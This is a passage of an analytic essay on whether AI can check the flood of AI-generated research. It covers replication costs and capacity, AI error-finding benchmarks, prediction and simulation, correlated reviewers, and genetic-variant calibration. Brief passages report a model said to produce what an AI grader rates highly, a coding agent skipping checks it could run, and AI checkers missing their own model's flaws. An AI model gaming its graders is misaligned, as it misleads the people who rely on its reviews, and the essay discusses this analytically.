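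Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published the replication results in April 2026, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started replications of 198 and finished 164, testing 274 claims in total. The work took about three years, or roughly 90 claims a year.

About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The effects were also much smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original papers. A replication can fail even if the original finding was correct, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in some important way.

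Replicators used existing data that the original researchers hadn't used for 66 of the 164 papers, and collected new data for the other 98. SCORE offered $3,000 to $7,800 for each replication with existing data, according to *SCORE Replications* (2022). HigherGov, a website that tracks US government spending, lists $6.76 million in DARPA funding for the Center for Open Science's part of SCORE. Dividing this by the 296 replications it ran (some claims had more than one) gives about $23,000 each. That figure includes the cost of other work, such as extracting 7,066 claims from papers, but leaves out much of the time that researchers gave for little or no pay.

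APE produced its papers in four months. Replicating one claim from each paper would cost $23 million, at $23,000 per replication, and would take 11 years at SCORE's pace.

The Institute for Replication, led by the economist Abel Brodeur at the University of Ottawa, works faster but mostly does a different job, rerunning and reanalysing recent papers, usually with the original data. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur and a large group of collaborators covered 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% were fully reproducible, although about a quarter contained coding errors. About 70% of the results held up when the teams tried other reasonable analyses. Many of the researchers were volunteers who received co-authorship, so the cost per paper is hard to compare with SCORE's.

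### What a rerun can catch

Reproducing a paper's results depends on having the original data and code. SCORE found data for only 24% of the 600 papers it assessed, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When both data and code were available, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Mistakes in formatting data or writing programs can cause these failures, and Brodeur told The New York Times (2026) that "sometimes the coding errors are crazy".

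AI-written studies should be easier to rerun than most human ones if, like Furman's, they come with all their code. Rerunning them can also be automated. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of data and code from five top economics journals, compared with the 143 papers that SCORE's researchers had reproduced. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. One mismatched number in an appendix is enough for a flag, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong.

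This progress is recent. In an experiment with 288 researchers, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI working with minimal guidance reproduced 37% of results. Teams of people did much better, and AI assistance didn't measurably help them. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones would presumably do better.

In *rcv-bench*, a Manifund funding proposal for a test of AI checkers, an agent that only reran the code was right on nine of 14 tasks. It failed on all three results that no longer held after a specified change to the analysis, and on both results that had no real evidence behind them. Fourteen tasks are too few to measure an error rate, but rerunning code can't by itself reveal that a dataset was invented.

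Trying other reasonable analyses of the same data catches some fragile results. In SCORE, at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 papers, and 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to run a grid of possible analyses for each finance paper, and on average about 24% of them supported the original result.

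These figures aren't directly comparable, because SCORE's analysts each made their own choices while the agents tried many combinations. Leaving out the questionable combinations lowered the result only slightly, to 23%. After the last round of audits, the agents' reanalyses of 69 papers still contained 108 serious problems, though only 14 of the problems could change an estimate.

In finance, AI can go beyond reanalysis to replication with new data. Schwartz and colleagues cite a project in which Muravyev used AI to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and then tested 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. Replication at this rate, more than ten times SCORE's yearly pace, was possible because markets produce new prices every day and companies already collect them. To replicate a study of a job training scheme, researchers may have to train more people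 and see whether they find work.

### Is this a backlog?

Many of these papers don't belong in a backlog. APE's papers are only candidate findings, since its developers don't yet claim that the results are established, and Furman treats the Paperwright papers the same way. The NHANES papers are findings, because their authors published them as true, but few people would pay thousands of dollars to test whether one more blood measurement is linked to depression. *The Economist* also mentions a comparison that found that APE papers differ from published ones mostly in their ideas, and even a correct result may not be worth replicating if the question is dull.

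Social scientists have never tried to replicate most human-written papers in their fields. SCORE's organisers planned a database of about 30,000 papers, and the project ran replications of 164. Tyner and colleagues argue that what happens to any single study matters little in the long run, because evidence builds up as other researchers return to the same question. On this view, most studies don't need a replication of their own.

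Unchecked studies most clearly count as a backlog when they are policy evaluations, which people may use to decide how to spend public money. Suppose a government is considering a $10 million subsidy because of one AI-written study. A $23,000 replication would be worth buying even if it had only a 1% chance of preventing a useless subsidy, since the expected saving would be $100,000. About half of SCORE's papers failed to replicate, so the real chance is probably much higher. The government might not be able to wait for the result, but the study would clearly be worth checking.

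Nobody knows how many social science studies are waiting to be replicated. Economists can register planned experiments, but no register lists finished studies that somebody wants replicated. A backlog probably exists, because replication capacity is so small that a few hundred important studies a year would exceed it. The number of AI-written papers is a poor guide to the backlog's size.

### The field estimate

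Reruns and replications need separate estimates because computers can do most of the first job but little of the second.

| | Rerunning the analysis | Replicating with new data |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | about 20,000 studies a year | perhaps 400 a year |
| Cost per check | perhaps $5 to $100 | $3,000 to $50,000 |
| Checking time | minutes to a day | several months to two years, longer for slow outcomes |
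| Checking capacity | probably more than 20,000 a year | perhaps 100 a year |
| Growth of output | perhaps 50% a year | perhaps 50% a year |
| Growth of capacity | at least doubling each year | about zero |

Most of these figures are guesses. The estimate of 20,000 studies is based on the assumption that everyone else together produces about six times as many as APE would at its early 2026 pace of 3,000 a year. Submissions to *Organization Science* grew by only about 19% a year, but the number of fully AI-generated studies is probably growing faster from a smaller base.

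The figure of 400 is based on the assumption that 2% of the studies merit a replication. Of the 1,000 APE papers, 158 had no severe error, so 2% would mean that about one in eight of those was also important enough to test. The capacity figure is based on the assumptions that researchers worldwide can run about 300 replications a year, roughly three times the pace of SCORE, which has ended, and that a third of them go to AI-generated findings.

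If output and capacity stayed at these levels, the replication backlog would grow by 300 a year. After three years, a new finding would wait nine years to be replicated. But these figures depend heavily on the assumption that 2% of studies merit a replication. If 10% did, the wait after three years would be 57 years. If only 0.2% did, researchers could replicate all of them promptly. Even if output grew 50% a year, a backlog wouldn't start until early 2029.

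AI could also take over the replications that need no new data, which accounted for 40% of the papers in SCORE. If the same share applied here, people would have 240 findings a year left to replicate, and after three years the wait would be about four years instead of nine.

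## Can AI systems do the checking?

AI can rerun an economist's code in minutes, but many claims come with neither code nor a formal proof. To check those, an AI system has to use judgement. It can look for errors in the manuscript, predict whether the claim will hold up, or simulate the experiment that would test it. AI can already find errors fairly well and at low cost. Its predictions are much less reliable, and its simulations can replace experiments only where scientists have already run many similar ones.

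### Where the 21% figure comes from

The ICLR paper *The Verification Bottleneck* states that current AI catches only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. That figure comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten AI models on 83 published papers. The papers contained 91 errors that the original authors had admitted, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so someone would have had to read about 16 reported problems to find one that matched.

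The average combines very different results for different types of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on 29 of the proof errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) with a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The paper compares these scores with o3's 21.1%, but o3 was tested on every type of error and graded more strictly. The improvement on proofs is therefore smaller than it looks, though still large.

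PAT splits a paper into parts and uses more computing on the difficult ones. A separate agent examines each part with access to the whole paper, and another merges the reports and searches the web to detect invented references. Asking a model the same question many times works less well. If each run reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding the serious one, ten runs produce about 100 reported problems to check and still have a 35% chance of missing the serious one.

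Google also offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a later survey, 11.6% of the 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of the 733 ICML respondents said PAT had found a theoretical error that took them over an hour to fix. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of the ICML respondents thought its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply.

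### Planting errors on purpose

A collection of retracted papers contains only errors that somebody noticed. Other researchers avoid this problem by planting errors in papers. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

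| Test | Caught by the best system | Caught by at least one system |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight subjects | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 70.6% | not given |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% | not given |

In all four tests, the best systems caught between 70% and 81% of the errors, and models released since then may do better. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents a paper, so checking all 20,000 AI-written social science studies in the previous estimate would cost about $6,000. For this kind of checking, AI can increase capacity as fast as it increases output.

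The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (recording the analysis plan in advance) and about reporting every measure the researchers used. No system pointed out that these were missing, although leaving out measures that showed no effect is an easy way to make a weak result look strong.

AI reviewers can also skip checks they are able to do. In the astrophysics test, the coding agent Claude Code could download the papers a manuscript cited but never did, and it caught at most 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, always retrieves cited papers, and it caught 47%.

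False alarms seem to be less of a problem than they were in 2025. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems unaltered papers, most systems were clearly wrong about fewer than 10% of the problems they reported. But reports of mathematical errors were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Users of Nguyen and colleagues' public reviewing tool complained mostly about false alarms and trivial comments.

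Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Even a reviewer that caught every error in the text couldn't tell that someone had mislabelled a blood sample.

### Predicting which claims will hold up

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human judgements of hypotheses. Twenty-six AI models proposed hypotheses based on each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Then 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses drawn from their own preprints for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

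Three AI models then rated hypotheses on the same scale. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models tended to give every hypothesis a fairly good score, which makes their ratings a poor way to choose what to test first.

Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In both biology and social science, it was then 67% accurate at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist considered more probable. The best general-purpose models were about 55% accurate. For comparison, on the different task of judging which of two conference papers was better, two human reviewers agreed 61% of the time.

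These scores measure agreement with experts, and nobody tested the hypotheses. The scientists also gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, so a model trained on their ratings may learn the same preference.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows a similar limitation. AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

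With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which was higher than its overall score. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, and Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

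There is some evidence, though, that AI can predict actual results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with the result changed. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. This is encouraging, but the test measured whether they could recognise a published result, and many published results don't replicate.

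### Simulations in place of experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Survey experiments suit language models unusually well because participants read a text and then answer questions about it. Predicting whether a training scheme helps people find work would be much harder, since that also depends on local employers and on what people do over the following months.

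A high correlation can also hide errors in the size of an effect. If a simulation doubled every effect, its results would still correlate perfectly with the real effects, but a government relying on it might pay for a policy that wasn't worth its cost.

AlphaFold is the best example of a prediction replacing an experiment. It could do this because biologists had already determined many thousands of protein structures in the laboratory, enough to both train and test the program. Materials scientists have a harder time because their standard simulation can't show that two metals will mix at random, no matter how many times they run it.

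Asking a language model to check a result is a poor substitute for measuring it. In their survey, Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a system that lets a language model use chemistry software. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Of the nine systems in the survey that could complete a whole research cycle on their own, seven only reran their code mechanically, which isn't an independent test of the result.

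A simulation can decisively check a finding only if researchers know how often it is right about new cases of the same kind, and they can learn that only from experiments. Simulations therefore save the most work in fields where researchers have already run many experiments.

### Ten reviewers with the same blind spots

Ten AI reviewers that each catch 60% of errors would almost certainly catch all 100 errors in a set of papers if their mistakes were independent. Each error would have a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, of getting past all ten.

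Now suppose that all ten reviewers have learned from similar data and overlook the same 36 errors. Each catches a random 60 of the other 64. One reviewer still catches 60 errors, and two together catch almost 64, but the other eight add almost nothing.

The larger danger is false confidence. Suppose half of all papers contain one serious error and the reviewers never raise false alarms. If one reviewer approves a paper, there is a 29% chance it contains an error. If all ten approve it, the chance is still 26%. An editor who assumed the reviewers were independent would estimate the chance at about 0.01%.

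Real AI reviewers are somewhere between these extremes. In Litvak's test, three runs of the same model found no more errors than one, but pooling the findings of all 11 systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have missed about one in 6,500 instead of seven in 100. In the astrophysics test, the correlations between the errors that different systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that two systems caught exactly the same errors. A second reviewer is therefore worth having if it works differently from the first.

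Different models can also miss the same type of error entirely. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models looked for 145 planted errors, and neither found any of the reversed trends among them.

An AI checker may be especially bad at finding faults in the model it is built from. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. They built a checker from each model to interpret models' internal activity. Each checker tended to miss its own model's fixation but caught the other model's. The fixations were artificial, but a model that gets a statistical method wrong could plausibly miss that error when it reviews its own paper.

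More studies don't solve this problem either. Bao and colleagues represent the result of an AI-assisted study as

*reported effect = true effect + shared bias + random error*

If each study typically has a random error of ten points and all the studies share a bias of five points, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error to about one point but leaves the bias unchanged, so the literature would look more precise while still being wrong.

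The generator may also learn to satisfy the checker. One commentator, Mowshowitz (2026), thinks in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. The effect doesn't require bad intent. If authors use an AI reviewer to fix their papers before submission, the remaining errors will be ones it can't detect, so a journal that uses the same reviewer will learn very little from its review.

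### What is a weak screen worth?

An unreliable AI judge can still save a lot of work if it is used only to decide what people test first. In the social science estimate, 400 findings a year merit a replication and researchers can replicate 100. If half the findings are true, as the SCORE results suggest, replicating 100 chosen at random will confirm about 50.

Suppose an AI screen passes 70% of true findings and 30% of false ones. It would send 200 findings a year on to replication, of which 140 are true, so the same 100 replications would confirm about 70. The backlog would grow by 100 a year instead of 300, and after three years a new finding would wait three years rather than nine. But the screen would also discard 60 true findings every year.

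A screen that chose findings at random could shorten the queue by the same amount. If it passed half of the true findings and half of the false ones, 200 would still go on to replication each year, but researchers would confirm only 50 and the screen would discard 100 true ones. Someone has to measure the two screens' errors to tell them apart, because the queue would be the same length with either one.

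Researchers could estimate what share of rejected findings are true by using 20 of their 100 yearly replications on a random sample of the findings the screen rejected. With the better screen, about six of those 20 would be true. Researchers would confirm about 62 findings a year instead of 70, but still more than the 50 they would confirm without a screen. After five years, their estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. By then the AI company would probably have replaced the model several times, so researchers would need to keep old versions running or start measuring again.

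### Which fields gain most?

Mathematics and theoretical computer science should gain the most from AI review, because the manuscript contains all the evidence and AI already finds most errors in proofs. AI reviewers can read new proofs that nobody has formalized yet, though autoformalization may soon make this less important. They could also help with statement audits, which have the longer queue, though a specialist would still have to make the final decision. If an AI's first reading cut the average audit from three days to one, the same 200 mathematicians could audit 1,000 statements a year, enough to keep up with the estimated output.

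Social science benefits a lot from cheap error-finding and could benefit more from a screen whose accuracy has been measured. But its replications would still need new data, and scientists thought AI's hypotheses were least likely to be true in this field.

In biology and materials science, how much AI checking helps depends on how many measurements already exist. Biologists have millions of measurements of gene variants to train and test a predictor on, but far fewer of how a new protein affects an animal's memory. Autonomous laboratories can add data quickly, but only from experiments that robots can run.

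Software gains less from AI judgement because running a test is usually faster and more convincing. Medicine probably gains least. AI could help choose which of the 200 new uses for old drugs to test each year, but every trial takes one to three years, so doctors would be slow to learn how often the AI had chosen badly.

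## What happens when unchecked findings are used?

People sometimes use findings before the decisive check has been done. A doctor may rely on a computer's prediction about a patient's gene, and a central banker may cite a study that no journal has accepted. Whether this is sensible depends partly on how likely the finding is to be true.

### How many positive results are true?

A positive result is one that supports the hypothesis, such as a statistically significant effect. The share of positive results that are true depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior), the probability that a test supports a true hypothesis (the power), and the probability that it supports a false one (the false-positive rate).

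*share of positives that are true = prior × power ÷ [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]*

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%. They get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positives are true. If only ten of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, the same test gives them eight true positives and about 50 false ones, and the share drops to 14%.

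The same rule is simpler with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the ratio of power to false-positive rate, which is 16 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. A second positive result from an independent test would multiply the odds by 16 again, raising the probability to 72%.

Mass generation can lower the prior because a system that runs thousands of studies soon uses up the promising ideas, whereas an economist with time for three studies a year will probably pick the best three. Automated systems may also raise the false-positive rate. If a system tries five independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports any significant result, the rate rises from 5% to about 23%. With a prior of 10%, at most a third of its positive results would be true.

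A good model can raise the prior instead. Suppose it screens the list with ten true hypotheses and keeps five of them, along with 4% of the false ones. About 11% of the remaining hypotheses are true, and testing them would give about four true positives and two false ones. Something like this happened in protein design, where better models have greatly reduced the number of designs that laboratories need to test. The benefit is smaller if the model and the test tend to make the same mistakes.

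### Conclusions that need several results

If a conclusion depends on ten results, and each has a 95% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 60% chance of being right (0.95¹⁰). To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a researcher would need each result to be about 99.5% certain.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten results shared the same possible flaw, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the conclusion would have a 95% chance of being correct. But one mistake could then invalidate several papers, as when a single sign error in OpenAI's October release invalidated one manuscript and the two that depended on it.

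Another result from that release depends on even more unchecked work. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the version for fractions remained open. OpenAI's model wrote a 62-page proof for that version, and Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by October 10. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

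Four other manuscripts cite the release's theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. This theorem is much safer to rely on because it has a formal proof that someone outside OpenAI has rechecked.

### Predictions in genetic diagnosis

Doctors already use computer predictions about gene variants, under rules that limit how much weight a prediction can carry. A laboratory classifies each variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Laner (2026) warns that correct classification is a matter of life or death for many patients, because treatment and prevention depend on it. For example, a woman with a pathogenic variant in the BRCA1 gene may decide to have her ovaries removed to prevent cancer.

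These predictions are in routine use. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, they helped classify 48% to 58% of missense variants, depending on the type of genetic test (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*).

Under American professional guidelines from 2015, a program's prediction about whether a genetic variant is harmful counted only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest level, and only if all the programs the laboratory used agreed. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (2022) calculated how much weight these predictions should get. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues ran 13 programs on variants that experts had already classified and calculated how much each score should change the odds that a variant is harmful. As the prior, they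 used their estimate that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are harmful.

| Strength of evidence | Points | Multiplies the odds by | Chance of harm with no other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.8 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 34 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98% |

Each point multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by about 2.4, so laboratories can add points instead of multiplying odds. On the scale in training slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026), a variant needs six points to be "likely pathogenic", a probability of about 90%, and ten to be "pathogenic". The best programs can provide strong evidence of harm, worth four points, so a variant with no other evidence remains uncertain.

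Pejaver and colleagues also recommend that a laboratory choose one program before seeing any scores. Otherwise it could try several and keep the most alarming result, much like the system that tries five analyses. They limit the combined weight of a prediction and the evidence that a variant is in an important part of the protein, because many programs already consider the variant's location.

Without calibration, the predictions would be much less reliable. Three popular older programs, used with their developers' cutoffs, flagged 29%, 50% and 65% of a large sample of rare variants as damaging. If only 4.41% of the sample is harmful, at most 15% of the variants flagged by even the most selective program could be harmful.

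Newer AI models have the same problem. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (2025), Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues found that a score of 0.564, the cutoff AlphaMissense's developers recommend, doesn't provide even supporting evidence that a variant is harmful. A variant needs a score of at least 0.792 to earn one point and 0.990 to earn four. They also object to the developers' claim that 32% of missense variants are "likely pathogenic", because the term has a stricter meaning in clinical use.

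Some geneticists worried that the new rules would produce too many strong predictions. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one strong prediction per person. In Toronto, the new weights typically changed the classification of about 5% of uncertain variants and moved none to "pathogenic".

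The change was largest, at 10%, in the Toronto hospital's test for Noonan syndrome, a developmental disorder. More than half of the reclassified variants in that test were in one gene, NF1. Dubé and colleagues warn that the programs may overestimate harm in some genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* examines one possible remedy, setting different cutoffs for different genes.

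### The withdrawn materials paper

Policymakers have no similar points system for deciding how much weight to give a new study. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. The paper shows how widely people can use a result before anyone confirms it, although it was a human's work about AI and not an AI-generated finding.

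The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and *Nature* covered the paper, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* Other researchers cited it dozens of times within about five months, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*.

On March 27, 2025, the Congressional Research Service presented the paper to US lawmakers as one of three case studies in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). Five days later, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited the same paper in her speech *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025).

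By then, Acemoglu and another MIT economist, David Autor, had reported their concerns, and the university had conducted a confidential review in early February. On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the site where it was posted. Privacy law and university policy prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, and most readers had no warning for more than three months.

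The formula for positive results would not have helped those readers. The paper reported effects very unlikely to be due to chance, but a low false-positive rate gives little reason to trust a result if the data are unreliable.

A blogger with a background in materials science lists, in The BS Detector, several warning signs that economists could easily miss. Very few American companies have more than 1,000 scientists working on new materials. The paper also used the same measure of novelty for very different kinds of material, such as metal alloys and biomaterials, and almost every result was clear and statistically significant. The blogger infers that the data were probably fabricated, but MIT's statement does not say so.

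The withdrawal affected the two official documents differently. The Congressional Research Service removed the study on the day of MIT's announcement and had to change its main conclusion, which relied on a contrast between three studies. In two of them, AI helped less experienced workers most, but in the withdrawn one it helped the most productive scientists.

In her speech, Lagarde cited the withdrawn paper to argue that high performers gain most from AI on complex tasks. She also cited studies of business owners and investors, so the argument still had some support after the withdrawal. In July 2026, the version of the speech on the bank's website still cited the paper without a correction.

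Errors in research that uses AI may spread especially quickly. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that in most fields, papers using AI methods were more likely than others to be cited at least once within three years.

### When is it reasonable to act early?

Waiting for the decisive check also has a cost. If the check will eventually settle the question, the choice is between acting now and acting once the result is known. Acting now is reasonable when

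*p × L > (1 − p) × H*

where *p* is the probability that the finding is true. *L* is the benefit lost by waiting if it is true, and *H* is the harm done by acting early if it is false, including any harm that nobody can undo later. The probability therefore has to be greater than *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*).

A variant with a strong prediction and no other evidence has a 61% chance of being harmful. Dubé and colleagues cite an average of 19 months for an uncertain variant to move to one of the two harmful classes. If extra scans during those months would do five times as much good when the variant is harmful as they would do harm when it isn't, they would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the variant is harmful is above 17%.

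Now suppose an unnecessary operation would do five times as much harm as delaying a necessary one. The probability would have to be above 83% to justify operating, so the patient should wait. These ratios are invented, and a doctor would also consider the patient's symptoms and family history, but the same prediction can justify a reversible action without justifying an irreversible one.

In pure mathematics, *H* can be close to zero. For decades number theorists proved theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems would have been correct as stated even if the hypothesis had been false. A mathematician can use an unchecked result from the October release in the same way, by stating it as an assumption. If someone later finds an error in the result, readers will know which conclusions depended on it.

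Acting early can also make the check harder to complete. If everyone with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis could take rentosertib before its phase 3 trial ended, fewer patients would agree to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Doctors would then take longer to learn whether the drug works, and this delay belongs in *H* too.

Lagarde argued in her speech that Europe should act as if predictions of rapid change from AI would prove correct, although she admitted not knowing whether they would. Her central concern was the harm that waiting could do, since Europe was still worse off for having been slow to take advantage of the internet. The argument is strongest for investments that would be useful anyway, such as better electricity networks, and weaker for data centres that would pay off only if demand for AI grew as fast as expected.

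Sometimes a quick second test is better than either acting or waiting. In the earlier example, a second test raised the chance that a hypothesis was true from 14% to 72%, which could be enough to change the decision.

### Sound findings that nobody uses

Rules that keep out false findings also keep out some true ones. Of 100 variants with a strong prediction of harm and no other evidence, about 61 are harmful, but laboratories will call all 100 uncertain. If they called them all harmful instead, they would be wrong about 39.

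The 2015 guidelines made this problem worse. Suppose a variant has two points from other evidence and a strong prediction. The 2015 guidelines allowed at most one point for the prediction, which left the variant uncertain with three. The new weights give the prediction four points, so the total is six and the variant becomes "likely pathogenic". In the Toronto hospital's broadest genetic tests, the new weights reclassified about 3% of uncertain variants, about 84% of them to "likely pathogenic". The laboratory could have run the prediction programs earlier, but the 2015 guidelines gave their results too little weight.

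When doctors ignore a correct prediction, the error is hard to notice because nobody announces it, whereas MIT could publicly disown a paper that people had used. A family whose test result is "uncertain" may never learn that the variant was harmful.

A scandal can also make people too sceptical, for example by leading a company to reject a useful tool. MIT's statement means the paper provides no reliable evidence about AI and materials discovery, but it doesn't show that such tools fail to help scientists.

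## How do long waits change what gets researched?

Researchers whose funding runs out before their findings can be checked have a reason to choose questions that can be checked sooner. Suppose a social scientist with five years of funding could study either a major job training scheme, where she would wait nine years for a replication, or a minor question that next year's survey will settle. She could get a confirmed result before her funding ends only by choosing the minor question.

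Long waits for verification affect what researchers choose to study only if their rewards depend on verified findings. Economics journals publish studies that nobody has replicated, so an economist can build a career without waiting for replications. But a drug company can't sell a drug until it has finished the trials, so longer waits for trials would give it a strong reason to work on diseases with shorter waits.

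### Does AI narrow the choice of topics?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a 2026 statement by a group of mathematicians, warns that as technology companies become more involved, some questions may get priority because they suit automated methods.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of a similar effect in other sciences. It covers 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers (0.75%) that used AI. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

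To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to map each paper to a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how wide a region random batches of AI papers and other papers covered. AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines. This is a small gap between two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by 4.63%.

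Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. This suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's work. But scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had little reason to stop using it.

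Hao and colleagues found that AI use depended heavily on how much data a topic had, and hardly at all on its funding priority or earlier impact. Plentiful data often makes claims quicker to check, but Hao and colleagues didn't measure checking times, so their study can't show that long waits narrowed the range of topics. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They left out mathematics and social science, and their results for large language models are preliminary.

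A shortage of checks could also lead more people to do checking. The essay *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks* argues that when AI makes some research tasks cheap, the remaining scarce tasks become more valuable and people spend more time on them. But this will happen slowly if universities keep giving most of the credit to whoever gets a result first.

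After thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended that departments give credit for formalizing proofs and explaining them clearly, and stop valuing the first proof above everything else. The report also suggests letting job applicants leave out their research plans for now, presumably because AI might solve the problems before the applicants start work.

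### Which finding should go first?

When a field can't check every finding, someone has to choose which to check first. One method is to rank findings by the expected value of information, which is the expected benefit of deciding after the check minus the expected benefit of the best decision made without it.

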